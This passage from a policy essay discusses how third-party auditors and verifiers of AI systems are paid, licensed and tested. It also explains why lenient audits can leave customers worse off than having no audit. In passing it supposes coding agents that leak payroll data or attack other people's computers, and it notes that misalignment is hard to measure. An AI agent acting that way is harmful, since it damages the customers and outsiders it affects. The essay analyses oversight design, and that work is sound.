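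Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar system in 2023. They argued that lawmakers lack the knowledge to write detailed technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. In their version, governments would require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. Competition would reward whoever found better and cheaper ways to reach the government's goals. Their private regulators could punish a developer without dropping it as a client, and Scholl criticises Fathom's plan for lacking this power.

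Scholl replies to Freedman that facts don't stay out of politics, as the disputes over safe vaccines show. This is true, but testing vaccines is still worthwhile. His argument about incentives is stronger, especially for alignment. Hadfield and Clark's system relies on the government noticing when a private regulator fails, which is feasible if the outcome is the number of road accidents. Nobody has a comparable measure of how aligned an agent is, and the first clear evidence of the worst failures might be a disaster.

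The customer's interests also matter. The company that uses the coding agent has reason to want a strict verifier when the company itself would be harmed, for example by a leak of its payroll data. But if the agent attacks somebody else's computers, outsiders suffer much of the harm, and both the provider and the customer may prefer a cheap and lenient verifier. Scholl likewise contrasts AI customers with building buyers, who usually want strict fire codes because they don't want their own property to burn down.

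Two California laws could weaken auditors' incentive to be lenient. AB 1405 bars an auditor from seeking a job with the client during an audit. An earlier draft would have banned such jobs for a further 12 months. SB 813 lets designated organisations accept payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may still hope for another contract. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have admitted they "have to be careful" so that companies will let them back in.

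Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Evaluators would no longer depend on one client for money, but they would still need that client's permission for access. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verification methods.

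A regulator could also raise p directly by secretly sending verifiers some systems with known faults. If one in ten of the faulty systems a verifier sees is planted, and the verifier loses its licence as soon as it passes a planted system, then pL is $2 million in the example above, twice the fee. Random assignment would then be less of a problem, because verifiers would have to compete at finding faults to keep their licences. But the planted faults would have to resemble natural misalignment, and researchers don't yet know how to ensure that. Planting faults in an audit of a whole company's procedures would also be very hard.

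### False reassurance and useful findings

Suppose that 10 of 100 developers have serious safety failings. A lenient auditor passes 9 of those 10 and 89 of the other 90. A developer that passed still has about a 9 per cent chance of having serious failings, hardly lower than the 10 per cent before the audit. A stricter auditor who passes only 3 of the 10, and the same 89 others, cuts the chance to about 3 per cent.

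The lenient audit helps slightly if customers understand that it proves little. But if they respond by giving every approved developer's agents access to twice as many payroll files, the number of files exposed to bad developers rises by 80 per cent, because nine bad developers with double access replace ten with ordinary access. False reassurance can therefore leave customers worse off than having no audit, even when the auditor reports honestly. Desai describes how this can happen when an evaluator finds little wrong in the narrow area it examined and customers take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

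Legal requirements don't necessarily help. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong ones can stop companies from testing for show, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only because a law demands it tend to do the minimum. A strict law also can't remove the difficulty of measurement. The group's overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remain "notoriously difficult" to build.

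These problems mostly affect audits that end in a pass, and outsiders can be useful without certifying anyone. The public learned much more about the Hugging Face breach from METR's investigation, which didn't end in a certificate for the company under investigation. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for conditions that would make such work easier. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and they want several groups to get the same access as a company's own safety staff. With several groups, a company would find it harder to rely on the most lenient one, and evaluators could check each other's work.

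A company choosing between two coding agents might find that one provider has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the other has a published assessment that lists three faults in its agent. The list of faults is probably more useful, even though the certificate looks better. The company can use the list to decide which permissions to withhold and which of the agent's reports its engineers should check. The certified provider's agent may have the same faults without anyone having looked for them.
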